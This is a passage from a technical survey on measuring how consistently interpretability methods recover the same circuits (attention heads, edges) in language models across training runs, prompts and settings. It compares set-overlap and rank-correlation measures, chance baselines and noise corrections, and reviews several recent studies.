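For most circuits the correction is small. When $k$ is a tiny part of $n$, Kuncheva's index is close to $r/k$, the plain share of components in common, and so is higher than the Jaccard index for the same circuits. If two circuits of 5 heads out of 144 share three, the Jaccard index is 0.43 and Kuncheva's is 0.59, so scores from papers that use different indices can't be compared directly. Negative values are also less informative than they look, because Kuncheva's index can reach −1 only when each set contains half the components. Two circuits of 5 heads out of 144 with nothing in common score −0.04.

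Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five properties that a stability measure should have:

- It works for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
- It falls as the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
- Its bounds do not depend on the number of features or the number selected.
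- It reaches its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and always does so then.
- Its expected value is constant for random selection.

They checked 15 published measures and found none with all five. The Jaccard index lacks only the last. Their own measure treats each set as a row of zeros and ones and looks at how much each column varies. For $M$ circuits from a pool of $n$ components, it is

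$$\hat\Phi = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{f=1}^{n}s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{n}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

where $\hat p_f$ is the share of circuits that include component $f$ and $\bar k$ is the average circuit size. If every component is in all the circuits or in none, the numerator is 0 and the measure is 1. With equal sizes it reduces to the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs.

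The measure is also identical to Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters, with training runs as the raters and components as the cases they classify. This equivalence provides confidence intervals and a test for whether one set of circuits is more stable than another. Nogueira and colleagues also adopt a scale from research on rater agreement, on which values below 0.40 count as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent. These labels are conventions from another subject and don't help much in deciding how much agreement a claim about circuits needs.

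*Stability Properties of Feature Selection Measures* (2024) proves that the measure's monotonicity can fail when circuits differ in size. The denominator depends on the average circuit size, so a collection with more variable selection can get the higher score. For example, in a pool of ten components, two single-component circuits with nothing in common differ in two components and score −0.11, while two five-component circuits that share three differ in four components and score 0.20. This ordering seems reasonable, but it violates monotonicity as stated.

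The correction for chance is also inexact when there are few circuits and their sizes differ. For two random sets of 10 and 40 heads out of 144, the measure averages −0.08 when it should average 0. This error disappears when the sizes are equal and shrinks as the number of circuits grows. If the 10 heads all lie inside the 40, the measure is 0.27, close to the Jaccard index of 0.25, so it doesn't replace containment.

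### Correlating whole rankings

Rank correlation drops the cut-off and compares the two importance vectors. Let $d_i$ be the difference between component $i$'s ranks in the two networks. Without ties, Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. For random rankings of $n$ components, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.33 for ten components and 0.08 for 144.

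Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of components. A pair is concordant if both networks put the same member first, and discordant otherwise:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ gives the probability that the two networks rank a randomly chosen pair of components in the same order, which is $(1+\tau)/2$. Spearman correlation squares the rank differences, so it is more sensitive to a few components whose ranks differ greatly between the networks.

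Spearman correlation and Kuncheva's index are closer relatives than they appear. As Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho*, point out, both are cases of ordinary Pearson correlation, applied either to ranks or to lists of zeros and ones. They also show that the average Spearman correlation over many rankings depends only on how much each component's rank varies:

$$\bar\rho = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{f}s_f^2}{(n^2-1)/12}$$

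Here $s_f^2$ is the sample variance of component $f$'s rank. With 50 training runs, computing these variances replaces 1,225 pairwise comparisons, provided that one matching identifies the components across all the runs. The variances also show which components cause the disagreement.

Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the list, where the circuit is. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024) argue that differences at the top of two lists should reduce their similarity much more than differences at the bottom. They turn each ranking into a probability distribution that favours the top places, then measure how far apart the distributions are.

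Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a simpler option. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their members, such as the results of two search engines. If $X_d$ is the number of components that appear in the top $d$ places of both rankings, then

$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^d\,\frac{X_d}{d}$$

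RBO is a weighted average of the overlap at every depth. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth, and the average depth is $1/(1-p)$. Setting $p = 0.9$ gives an average depth of 10, which suits a circuit of about 10 components. RBO can also handle components without a match, which appear in only one list, whereas Spearman and Kendall need both ranks for every component.

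RBO has no correction for chance. Two random rankings of the same $n$ components share a fraction $d/n$ of their top $d$ places on average, so the expected score is

$$\text{RBO}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-p^n}{n(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.9$ this is 0.07 for 144 heads but 0.65 for ten components.

### Ten components, two kinds of disagreement

Suppose run A ranks ten components from 1 to 10. Run B might keep the top three in place and reverse the other seven, giving 1, 2, 3, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4. Or it might swap the top three with the next three, giving 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10.

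| Measure | Top three kept, rest reversed | Places 1–3 and 4–6 exchanged | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 Jaccard index | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Top-6 Jaccard index | 0.33 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Spearman | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0 |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Reversing the lower seven of the ten components changes their ranks by 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. The squared changes add up to 112, so the Spearman correlation is $1-672/990=0.32$. Of the 45 pairs, 21 change order, so Kendall's coefficient is $(24-21)/45=0.07$. Exchanging places 1–3 with places 4–6 instead moves six components three places each. The squared changes then add up to 54 and only nine pairs change order, so both coefficients are much higher, at 0.67 for Spearman and 0.60 for Kendall.

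If the circuit has three components, the first case is perfect replication and the second is complete failure, but Spearman and Kendall both score the second case higher. Moving the cut-off from three to six also reverses the order of the two cases under the Jaccard index. RBO with $p=0.5$ scores the first case much higher, while $p=0.9$ narrows the gap and leaves the second case barely above chance. RBO therefore avoids a hard cut-off, but the choice of $p$ still determines how far down the list disagreement affects the score.

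### Ties, signs and the long tail

Most components have little effect on any one behaviour. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar calculated a participation ratio of about 51, meaning the importance scores were about as concentrated as if 51 of the 2,041 edges shared the total equally. The other edges make up 97% of the list, and their order may be mostly noise.

This can make Spearman correlation almost useless for judging a circuit. If two extractions rank the same 51 edges at the top in the same order and the remaining 1,990 at random, the expected Spearman correlation is only 0.07. If the two rankings differ only in that the top 51 edges swap places with the next 51, the correlation is above 0.999, even though the top-51 Jaccard index is 0.

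The scoring method adds noise to the rankings. On a coarser IOI graph with 325 edges, Senthil Kumar compared gradient-based scores with exact effects in the same network, using 16 prompts, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.545. Rankings scored this way from two training runs could therefore correlate only modestly even if the true rankings were very similar.

Correlating only the components that reach the top $k$ in at least one run lowers the correlation, because many of the selected components rank high in one run and low in the other. For unrelated rankings whose top-$k$ sets don't overlap, the correlation within the union of those sets averages about −0.75. The observed correlation should therefore be compared with the chance level, found by applying the same selection to randomly permuted rankings.

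Ties complicate rank correlation when many components have a score of exactly zero. For Spearman correlation, the usual solution is to give tied components the average of the ranks they occupy and then calculate the Pearson correlation of the ranks, because the short formula above no longer applies. Kendall's coefficient has a version, $\tau_b$, that corrects for ties.

Sorting software often leaves tied items in their original order, which creates false agreement. Suppose 100 of 144 heads score zero in each of two extractions, but the extractions are otherwise unrelated. If ties stay in head-number order in both lists, the expected Spearman correlation is about 0.23. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same kind of inflation in search-engine results when they broke ties by document number. They offer three versions of RBO for tied data. One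 treats tied items as truly sharing a rank, another averages over all the ways to break the ties, and the third corrects for lost information. They intend the third for comparisons in which neither ranking is the reference, as with two training runs.

Importance scores also have signs. Ranking by the size of the effect puts the two IOI heads that lower the right answer's score near the top, while ranking by signed score puts them at the opposite end from the name movers. Size is the better basis for deciding which heads belong to the circuit, since a head that lowers the right answer's score still helps determine the network's output. But if a head raises that score in one network and its match lowers it by the same amount in the other, ranking by size treats them as a perfect match. Reporting how many shared components have the same sign would reveal such disagreements.

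### Agreement that comes from the architecture

The chance levels so far assume that every component is equally likely to enter the circuit. In a real network, importance often depends on depth. If both networks rely on the later layers for a task, their importance vectors will correlate even when the rankings of heads within each layer are unrelated. For instance, if layers account for half the variance in the ranks and the pattern of layers is the same in both networks, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.5.

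Sets have the same problem. For two random circuits of 26 heads out of 144, the chance level is 0.10. If both circuits take all their heads from the same four layers, only 48 heads are really in play, and the chance level rises to 0.37. A fairer baseline keeps the number of heads in each layer fixed. If circuits $A$ and $B$ take $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads from layer $\ell$, which has $n_\ell$ heads, the expected overlap is

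$$E[r] = \sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

For importance vectors, the equivalent is to shuffle the scores only within each layer. The choice of heads within a layer can matter a great deal. When Senthil Kumar replaced each head that fed the output of a condensed circuit with another head from the same layer, accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits. So agreement about layers alone is weak evidence that two circuits work the same way.

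Ranking MLP layers and attention heads together can hide disagreement about the heads, because an MLP layer may have a large effect on almost any task. If two runs of GPT-2 small both rank the 12 MLP layers first, the top-12 Jaccard index is 1 even if the runs rank the heads differently. Calculating agreement separately for each component type avoids this.

Some components also matter for many behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks within each of several language models. In the Gemma-2 models, component-level circuits found with one scoring method had Jaccard indices of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks, and the circuits for IOI and a Boolean logic task were identical. Neuron-level circuits barely overlapped, with indices of at most 0.19 except between two related sets of science questions. With another scoring method, the average overlap between tasks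 fell from about 0.38 to nearly zero as a stricter threshold shrank the circuits.

If two different tasks can have identical circuits in one network, high between-run agreement on IOI may only mean that both networks have the same general-purpose components. Overlap between tasks is therefore a more demanding baseline than overlap between random sets. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits across tasks in five language models. They found little overlap between circuits for grammatical tasks and circuits for tasks such as reasoning. But grammatical tasks also overlapped little with each other, so the low score between the groups was not evidence of a separate grammar network. Likewise, a between-run score for IOI is more convincing if it clearly exceeds the score between IOI in one run and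 different tasks in the other.

### Which measure for which question

The Jaccard index suits the claim that two training runs use the same components for a behaviour. It should be reported with the sizes of both circuits, the size of the pool and a chance level. Kuncheva's index is a good substitute when the circuits are the same size and make up a large part of the network. Containment suits the weaker claim that one circuit includes the other.

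Spearman and Kendall correlations measure how similarly two networks rank all their components by importance to the behaviour. RBO is more useful when the top of the ranking matters most but the circuit has no natural cutoff.

Reporting set overlap and rank correlation together helps to diagnose a disagreement. A stable circuit with a noisy tail would produce a high Jaccard index and a low Spearman correlation. A low index with a high correlation has at least two explanations. The runs may agree closely and differ only in which components fall just inside the cut-off, or they may share a pattern across layers while using different heads. Varying $k$ helps to separate these explanations, because near misses become matches when the cut-off moves a little, as they did between $k=3$ and $k=6$ in the ten-component example. If the runs use different heads, the index should stay near the layer-adjusted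 chance level over a wide range of $k$. Plotting both measures against $k$ is more informative than reporting a score at one cut-off, and it prevents a researcher from choosing the cut-off that gives the most favourable result.

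## Separating differences between networks from noise in the method

Researchers need to know the within-run agreement before they can interpret a between-run score, because within-run agreement is in effect a ceiling on between-run agreement. For example, if two separately trained networks have a between-run Jaccard index of 0.40 and two extractions from the same network average 0.95, the networks probably do rely on different components. If extractions from the same network average only 0.45, the method gives inconsistent results even on the same network, and the two networks could be almost identical.

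### Repeating the extraction

Researchers take several networks trained from different seeds and extract the circuit several times from each, using fresh prompts each time but the same settings. The within-run score is the average agreement between pairs of extractions from the same network, and the between-run score is the average for pairs from different networks, after matching their components.

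Let $p_f$ be the probability that an extraction from network A includes component $f$, and $q_f$ the probability that an extraction from network B includes its match. Two extractions from A share $\sum_f p_f^2$ components on average, while one from A and one from B share $\sum_f p_f q_f$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_f p_f q_f \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_f p_f^2 \,\sum_f q_f^2}$$

On average, two networks can't share more components than the geometric mean of the numbers each shares with itself when the method is repeated. This limit is exact for the number of shared components and approximate for the Jaccard index.

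Suppose each circuit has 20 of 144 heads. Two extractions from the same network share 15 heads on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.60, and extractions from different networks share 10, for an index of 0.33. Random sets of this size would share 2.8 heads on average, so the above-chance overlap between networks is $(10-2.8)/(15-2.8) = 0.59$ of the above-chance overlap within one network. The networks do differ, but by much less than one would infer from the index of 0.33 alone.

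The repeated extractions have to include every source of noise that affects the between-run comparison. For instance, if researchers use the same prompts for both networks but fresh prompts for each within-run repeat, quirks of the shared prompts will affect both circuits in similar ways. The between-run score could then exceed the within-run score, which is meant to be its ceiling.

The order in which a method visits attention heads is a less obvious source of noise. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) works backwards through a network and removes each unnecessary edge. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC's circuits varied substantially when only the visiting order within a layer changed. Each training run numbers its heads arbitrarily, so comparisons between runs automatically include this noise, while repeated extractions from one network include it only if the researcher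 shuffles the heads.

Matching errors lower only the between-run score, because extractions from one network need no matching. In the example above, if the matching finds the right partner for 80% of heads, two networks with equivalent circuits would share about 12 heads instead of 15. Repeating the extraction doesn't reveal this loss, so the comparison will count it as a difference between the networks.

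### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

For importance vectors, there is a standard correction for noise. Suppose the vectors from two networks have a correlation of 0.45, while repeated extractions correlate at 0.6 within the first network and 0.7 within the second. The within-network correlations are called reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by their geometric mean estimates what it would be without noise:

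$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7}} \approx 0.69$$

On these figures, noise explains much of the low correlation, but the two networks would still rank their components differently if every score were exact.

The correction treats each measured score as a true score plus an error. Errors that are independent between the networks don't change the covariance of the two vectors on average, but they add variance to each vector, which shrinks the correlation. A vector's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores.

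Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Shared prompts would violate it, and so would a scoring method that overrates the same kind of component in every network. Repeating the extraction can't reveal such a bias, because the bias recurs each time. Senthil Kumar's gradient-based scores agreed only moderately with exact effects, yet repeating the gradient method on new prompts might still give a reliability close to 1. The corrected figure therefore estimates how well the networks agree on whatever the method measures.

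The correction is also only approximate for Spearman correlation, because equal errors in scores can cause unequal errors in ranks, especially in the long tail of unimportant components.

Errors in the reliabilities also affect the corrected correlation. If both reliabilities are really 0.1 lower than measured, the corrected correlation rises from 0.69 to 0.82, and if both are 0.1 higher, it falls to 0.60. It can also exceed 1, which means that sampling error is large or an assumption is wrong. Papers should therefore report the observed correlation and both reliabilities alongside the corrected value.

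Averaging the scores of four extractions per network provides a partial check on the correction. If the errors are independent from one extraction to the next, averaging should raise the reliabilities from 0.6 and 0.7 to about 0.86 and 0.90, and the observed correlation from 0.45 to about 0.61. If the correlation barely rises, the correction was probably too large.

### Ten runs, 45 pairs

Ten training runs give 45 pairs of networks, but the 45 scores are not independent, because each run contributes to nine of them. One unusual network would lower all nine of its scores. Error bars should therefore treat the ten runs as the independent units.

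Treating the pairs as independent can make the error bars much too short. Suppose there are ten runs, and each pair's score is the sum of two independent effects, one from each run, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over all 45 pairs is then twice the average of the ten effects, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/10$. Treating the pairs as independent gives $2\sigma^2/45$, which is nine times too small, so the error bars are three times too short. If the scores also contain noise specific to each pair, the variance is underestimated by a smaller factor.

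The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which draws ten runs with replacement from the original ten, keeping all the extractions from each run together. Repeating this thousands of times and computing the average within-run and between-run scores for each sample gives an interval for the difference between them.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) follows the same rule for combinations of analysis settings, resampling the settings 10,000 times rather than the pairs. Drawing with replacement selects some units more than once, and a unit paired with its own copy agrees perfectly. With ten runs, about a tenth of the pairs in each draw are such self-pairs, which raises an average Jaccard index of 0.30 to 0.37. Excluding them fixes most of the problem. Mahale kept them and found the intervals unusable for groups of two to five settings.

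For very small groups of networks, showing all the scores is more informative than relying on an interval. Bali and colleagues, for example, trained five networks for each of their largest configurations, which gives ten pairs but only five independent units.

### How much the prompts change the circuit

Méloux and colleagues measured the noise in edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which refines the gradient-based scoring described earlier by averaging gradients at points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement and a task in which the model completes a range of years.

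Much of the noise comes from variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For the basic gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of about 10% of the mean, which is still enough to reorder edges near the cut-off.

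When Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts with replacement, the resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56, averaged over all models and tasks. The Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 small. The mean was 0.79 for new data sets of the same general kind and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. It is surprising that redrawing gave lower agreement than paraphrasing, since redrawing only changes how often each original prompt appears. But the study did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the averages cover different tasks and it is hard to tell how much of the gap is real.

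Under one tentative proposal, a circuit is stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redraws. A fixed threshold is useful because it prompts researchers to report the index, but it ignores circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a network's components have an index of about 0.82, so they would pass.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran EAP-IG on six language models and two tasks, with three samples of prompts each, and found mean Jaccard indices between 0.80 and 0.92. Their circuits kept 70% of all heads and MLP layers, so chance alone would give about 0.54. On Kuncheva's index, which corrects for chance, the same results run from about 0.63 to 0.86, which is lower but still good agreement.

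Fresh prompts also need a clear definition, because some of the variation they cause isn't noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that corresponded to different sentence templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Single prompts give noisy scores, but random noise would not group the circuits by template.

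If two extractions use different mixes of prompt templates, the within-run score will fall even though the method has correctly detected two mechanisms. The ceiling will then be too low, and a real difference between networks may look like noise. Keeping the mix fixed avoids this, as does analyzing each template separately.

### How much the settings change it

Changing the method's settings can alter the circuit far more than changing the prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical circuit among them. The lowest Jaccard indices were 0.086 for the year task and 0.071 for IOI.

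The IOI score compares a circuit of nine edges with one of six, which implies that they share a single edge. Both circuits reproduced the behaviour poorly, giving different answers from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their small overlap isn't surprising. The year-task circuits worked better, with errors on about 20% of prompts. The low score there compares a circuit of ten edges with one of 28, so it would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

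Mahale varied the settings on a much larger scale, for IOI in GPT-2 small. The study crossed seven choices that competent analysts might make differently, including the scoring method, the type of ablation, the measure of success, the size threshold and the seed that selects the prompts. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. In the rest, no circuit met the threshold.

Across all pairs of these circuits, the mean Jaccard index was 0.14 and the median was 0.04. Only 1% of pairs scored above 0.8. At the median circuit size of 200 edges, the index expected by chance is about 0.003, so the mean is 45 times chance but still very low. If two teams trained separate networks and analysed them with different settings, an index of 0.14 between their circuits would not be evidence that the networks differ.

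Mahale asked whether companies could use circuits in the technical documentation that European law requires for high-risk AI systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. The statements differed for 73% of pairs, out of a possible maximum of 89% with nine kinds of statement. The disagreement was about more than details, since the two most common statements placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers (41% of circuits) or the late layers (28%). When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

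Fixing one setting reduces disagreement only a little. The statements still differed for 59% of pairs when the measure of success was fixed, and for at least 70% when any other single setting was fixed. Fixing the prompt seed lowered the share of differing pairs by 0.09 percentage points.

This last figure shows that prompt sampling has a small effect compared with the choice of settings, which is consistent with Méloux and colleagues' finding that the choice of prompts matters. Mahale fixed the seed while the other six choices continued to vary, and their effect was so large that removing a modest source of noise would barely show. The outcome was also a coarse statement, which can stay the same while many edges change. To find a within-run ceiling, a researcher has to vary only the prompts.

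A single configuration, even when applied to every network, may favour components that agree or components that differ. Repeating the whole comparison under several defensible configurations would show whether the gap between within-run and between-run agreement depends on the choice of configuration.

### Why circuit size can reverse a comparison

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones and turned them into statements. Over the whole collection, the statements differed for 73% of pairs with the discovered circuits and 68% with the random ones, so circuit discovery appeared less stable than chance.

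The program produces the same statement for every large random circuit, because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. About 45% of the circuits were this large, and their automatic agreement with one another lowered the random collection's overall rate of disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the order reversed, with disagreement in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

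The advantage of discovered circuits comes from small circuits. At 50 edges, the statements for discovered circuits differed in 46% of pairs, compared with 73% for random circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the statements differed more often for discovered circuits than for random ones, and at 5,000 edges or more, they never differed for either kind. Pairs of ten-edge circuits make up just over half of all equal-size pairs, so they largely determine the overall result.

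Comparing the edges themselves would avoid the automatic agreement, because two random sets of 1,000 edges have a Jaccard index of only about 0.016 even though both touch every component. But differences in circuit size also distort Jaccard comparisons, so if one network tends to give larger circuits than another, within-run and between-run scores should be compared at matched sizes.

### Different circuits, different mistakes

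Low overlap would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable in practice. Mahale tested this by recording which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits had about the same accuracy and were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is barely above the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

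Mahale concludes that the circuits are not alternative descriptions of one mechanism, but the low kappa is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy among the smallest circuits was about 51%, close to chance for a choice between two names. Circuits whose answers are random will have a kappa near 0 whatever mechanism the full network uses.

The larger circuits are more informative. Accuracy rose to 95% and agreement to 92%, but kappa did not exceed 0.047 at any size. At that accuracy, kappa mostly depends on whether the circuits fail on the same few prompts. Two circuits could both contain the main mechanism but fail in unrelated ways because each lacks different small edges. The result, which comes from one model and one task, is evidence against treating the circuits as fully interchangeable, but it doesn't show whether the successful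 ones share a core computation.

### When repeated extractions agree by chance

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, measured within-run agreement in a more controlled setting. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Some networks were dense, with all their weights usable, and others were sparse, with 75% of the weights held at zero. They ran the extraction twice on the same network, grouped the connections by properties such as layer and component type, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups.

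The average Jaccard index between repeats was 0.78 to 0.80, but on the sparse networks, random selections of ten groups scored 0.75 to 0.77. Most of the agreement there was unavoidable because there were so few candidates. Two random choices of ten from a pool of 11 or 12 would give a similar score. At most one of 18 individual comparisons exceeded chance at the 5% level, about what false positives alone would produce. The dense networks had similar raw scores but a chance level a little over 0.6, so their agreement was more meaningful.

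RBO gave a clearer result, 0.86 to 0.88 for both kinds of network, compared with about 0.40 for random orderings. In the sparse networks, the membership of the top ten groups was almost predetermined, but their order was not, and the extraction reproduced that order well. A researcher who reported only the Jaccard index would conclude that repeatability was barely above chance, even though the method found much the same ranking each time.

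Sheng and Fu also compared networks trained from different seeds. For the same ten groups, the average index ranged from 0.36 to 0.55 depending on sparsity. Subtracting these scores from the within-run 0.78 to 0.80 doesn't measure the effect of training, because the between-run comparisons used a different implementation of the extraction and a different selection of tasks, and they have no chance level of their own.

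For attention heads, agreement across training seeds was much higher, between 0.53 and 0.95, but this is almost certainly an artefact. Sheng and Fu identified heads by number, which should give separately trained networks almost no agreement. Two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024 would have an average index of about 0.005. But many heads had exactly the same score, and the software broke these ties in head order, so it tended to select the same numbers in every network. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random in a comparison between a dense and a sparse network, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.03. They did not repeat this check across training seeds, but those comparisons used the same tie-breaking rule.

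Running a deterministic procedure twice on the same network and prompts gives identical circuits, even if some of its choices are arbitrary. Each repeat therefore needs to break ties at random and, for ACDC, shuffle the order of the heads.

### Making the method less noisy

A more stable method raises the ceiling and makes smaller differences between networks detectable. Wu and colleagues try to improve the scores themselves. EAP-IG moves the input in $K$ equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies by the total change in the component's activation $a$. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

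$$S_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k), \qquad S_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Here $M$ is the measure of success, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ is the activation at that input.

The difference matters when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path and then stays there. The gradient is 2 during the rise and 0 afterwards, when the output no longer depends on the activation. CEAP gives the component's real effect, which is 2, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradient over the whole path and gives 0.2.

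Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives the larger score to the branch whose replacement changes the output more, which EAP-IG doesn't guarantee. To test stability in four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. CEAP's Jaccard indices were about the same as EAP-IG's or higher, and its circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. Four circuits give six pairs but only four independent units, so small differences in a single setting are weak evidence, and the consistency across models and tasks is better evidence.

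*Certified Circuits* instead leaves unstable components out. The procedure deletes each example from the data with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, extracts a circuit from what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the extractions, and is ruled out if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the component stays out of the circuit.

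The procedure comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, every decision to include or exclude a component would remain the same after up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the data, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The main image experiments use $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives a guarantee against a single change. The language experiments reach guarantees against up to 59 changes by deleting 99% of the examples, so with 100 prompts, each extraction uses one prompt on average. The guarantee still holds, but it applies to a circuit assembled by voting across extractions from very small samples.

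The overlap of 0.973 between repeats is a narrower measure than within-run agreement on fresh data, because every repeat started from the same images. With 1,000 deletions per repeat, the estimated inclusion rate of a component near the 0.95 threshold has a standard error of about 0.007, so only components very close to the threshold can cross it between repeats. The high overlap mainly shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to estimate inclusion rates reliably.

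A more demanding test repeated the extraction on different kinds of images of the same objects, such as objects in unusual settings. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did, which supports the idea that certification removes components that depend on the particular images. Some of this gain follows from the method itself, however, because discarding components that vary tends to leave similar circuits each time.

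Neither Wu and colleagues nor *Certified Circuits* retrained a network, so it remains untested whether these methods increase between-run agreement. If noise was hiding a common circuit, the between-run score should rise along with the within-run score. If the networks use different components, only the within-run score should rise.

Certification could make such a test more precise. If a component is certified as part of the circuit in one network and its match is certified as outside the circuit in another, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference. If the method abstains on either component, it remains unclear whether the networks differ, whereas an ordinary Jaccard index would often count the pair as a disagreement.

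## Agreement on attention heads across training runs

The early evidence that language-model circuits recur came from comparing checkpoints and model sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models of several sizes. By Biderman and colleagues' summary, the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the specific components could change. These comparisons don't settle whether circuits recur across independent training runs, because a later checkpoint continues the same run and a larger model has a different architecture. A few later studies compared attention heads in networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

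### Six runs, six sets of heads

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model with 8 layers of 16 heads. The training data were simple children's stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which a secret code word appears early in a text and the model has to repeat it when asked. All six runs learned the task.

The heads for each run come from a spectral signal rather than from ablation. The method collects a head's output at the question on 2,000 examples and measures how many directions those outputs occupy. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the resulting matrix, the participation ratio is

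$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

A value near 1 means that the head writes much the same thing whatever the code word is. In the run with seed 42 (s42), four heads rose from about 2 at step 400 to more than 20 by step 1,000, as the model learned the task. The selected heads are those whose ratio changed most during training. These are the six sets, with layers counted from 0:

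| Run | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| s42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| s271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| s149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| s256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| s123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| s314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

Twelve of the 15 pairs of runs share no head number, so their Jaccard index is 0. The other three pairs are s149 and s256 (0.25), s149 and s123 (0.22), and s256 and s123 (0.10). The mean over all pairs is 0.038, compared with about 0.02 expected for random sets of the same sizes.

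The overlap is no greater than chance once the baseline accounts for layers, although it is twice the level expected when layers are ignored. In five of the six runs, all the circuit's heads are in layers 5 to 7, which contain only 48 heads. If each run keeps its number of heads per layer and the heads within each layer are chosen at random, the 15 pairs of runs should share 5.1 heads in total, and they share five. Head numbers therefore match about as often as they would if the numbering were arbitrary.

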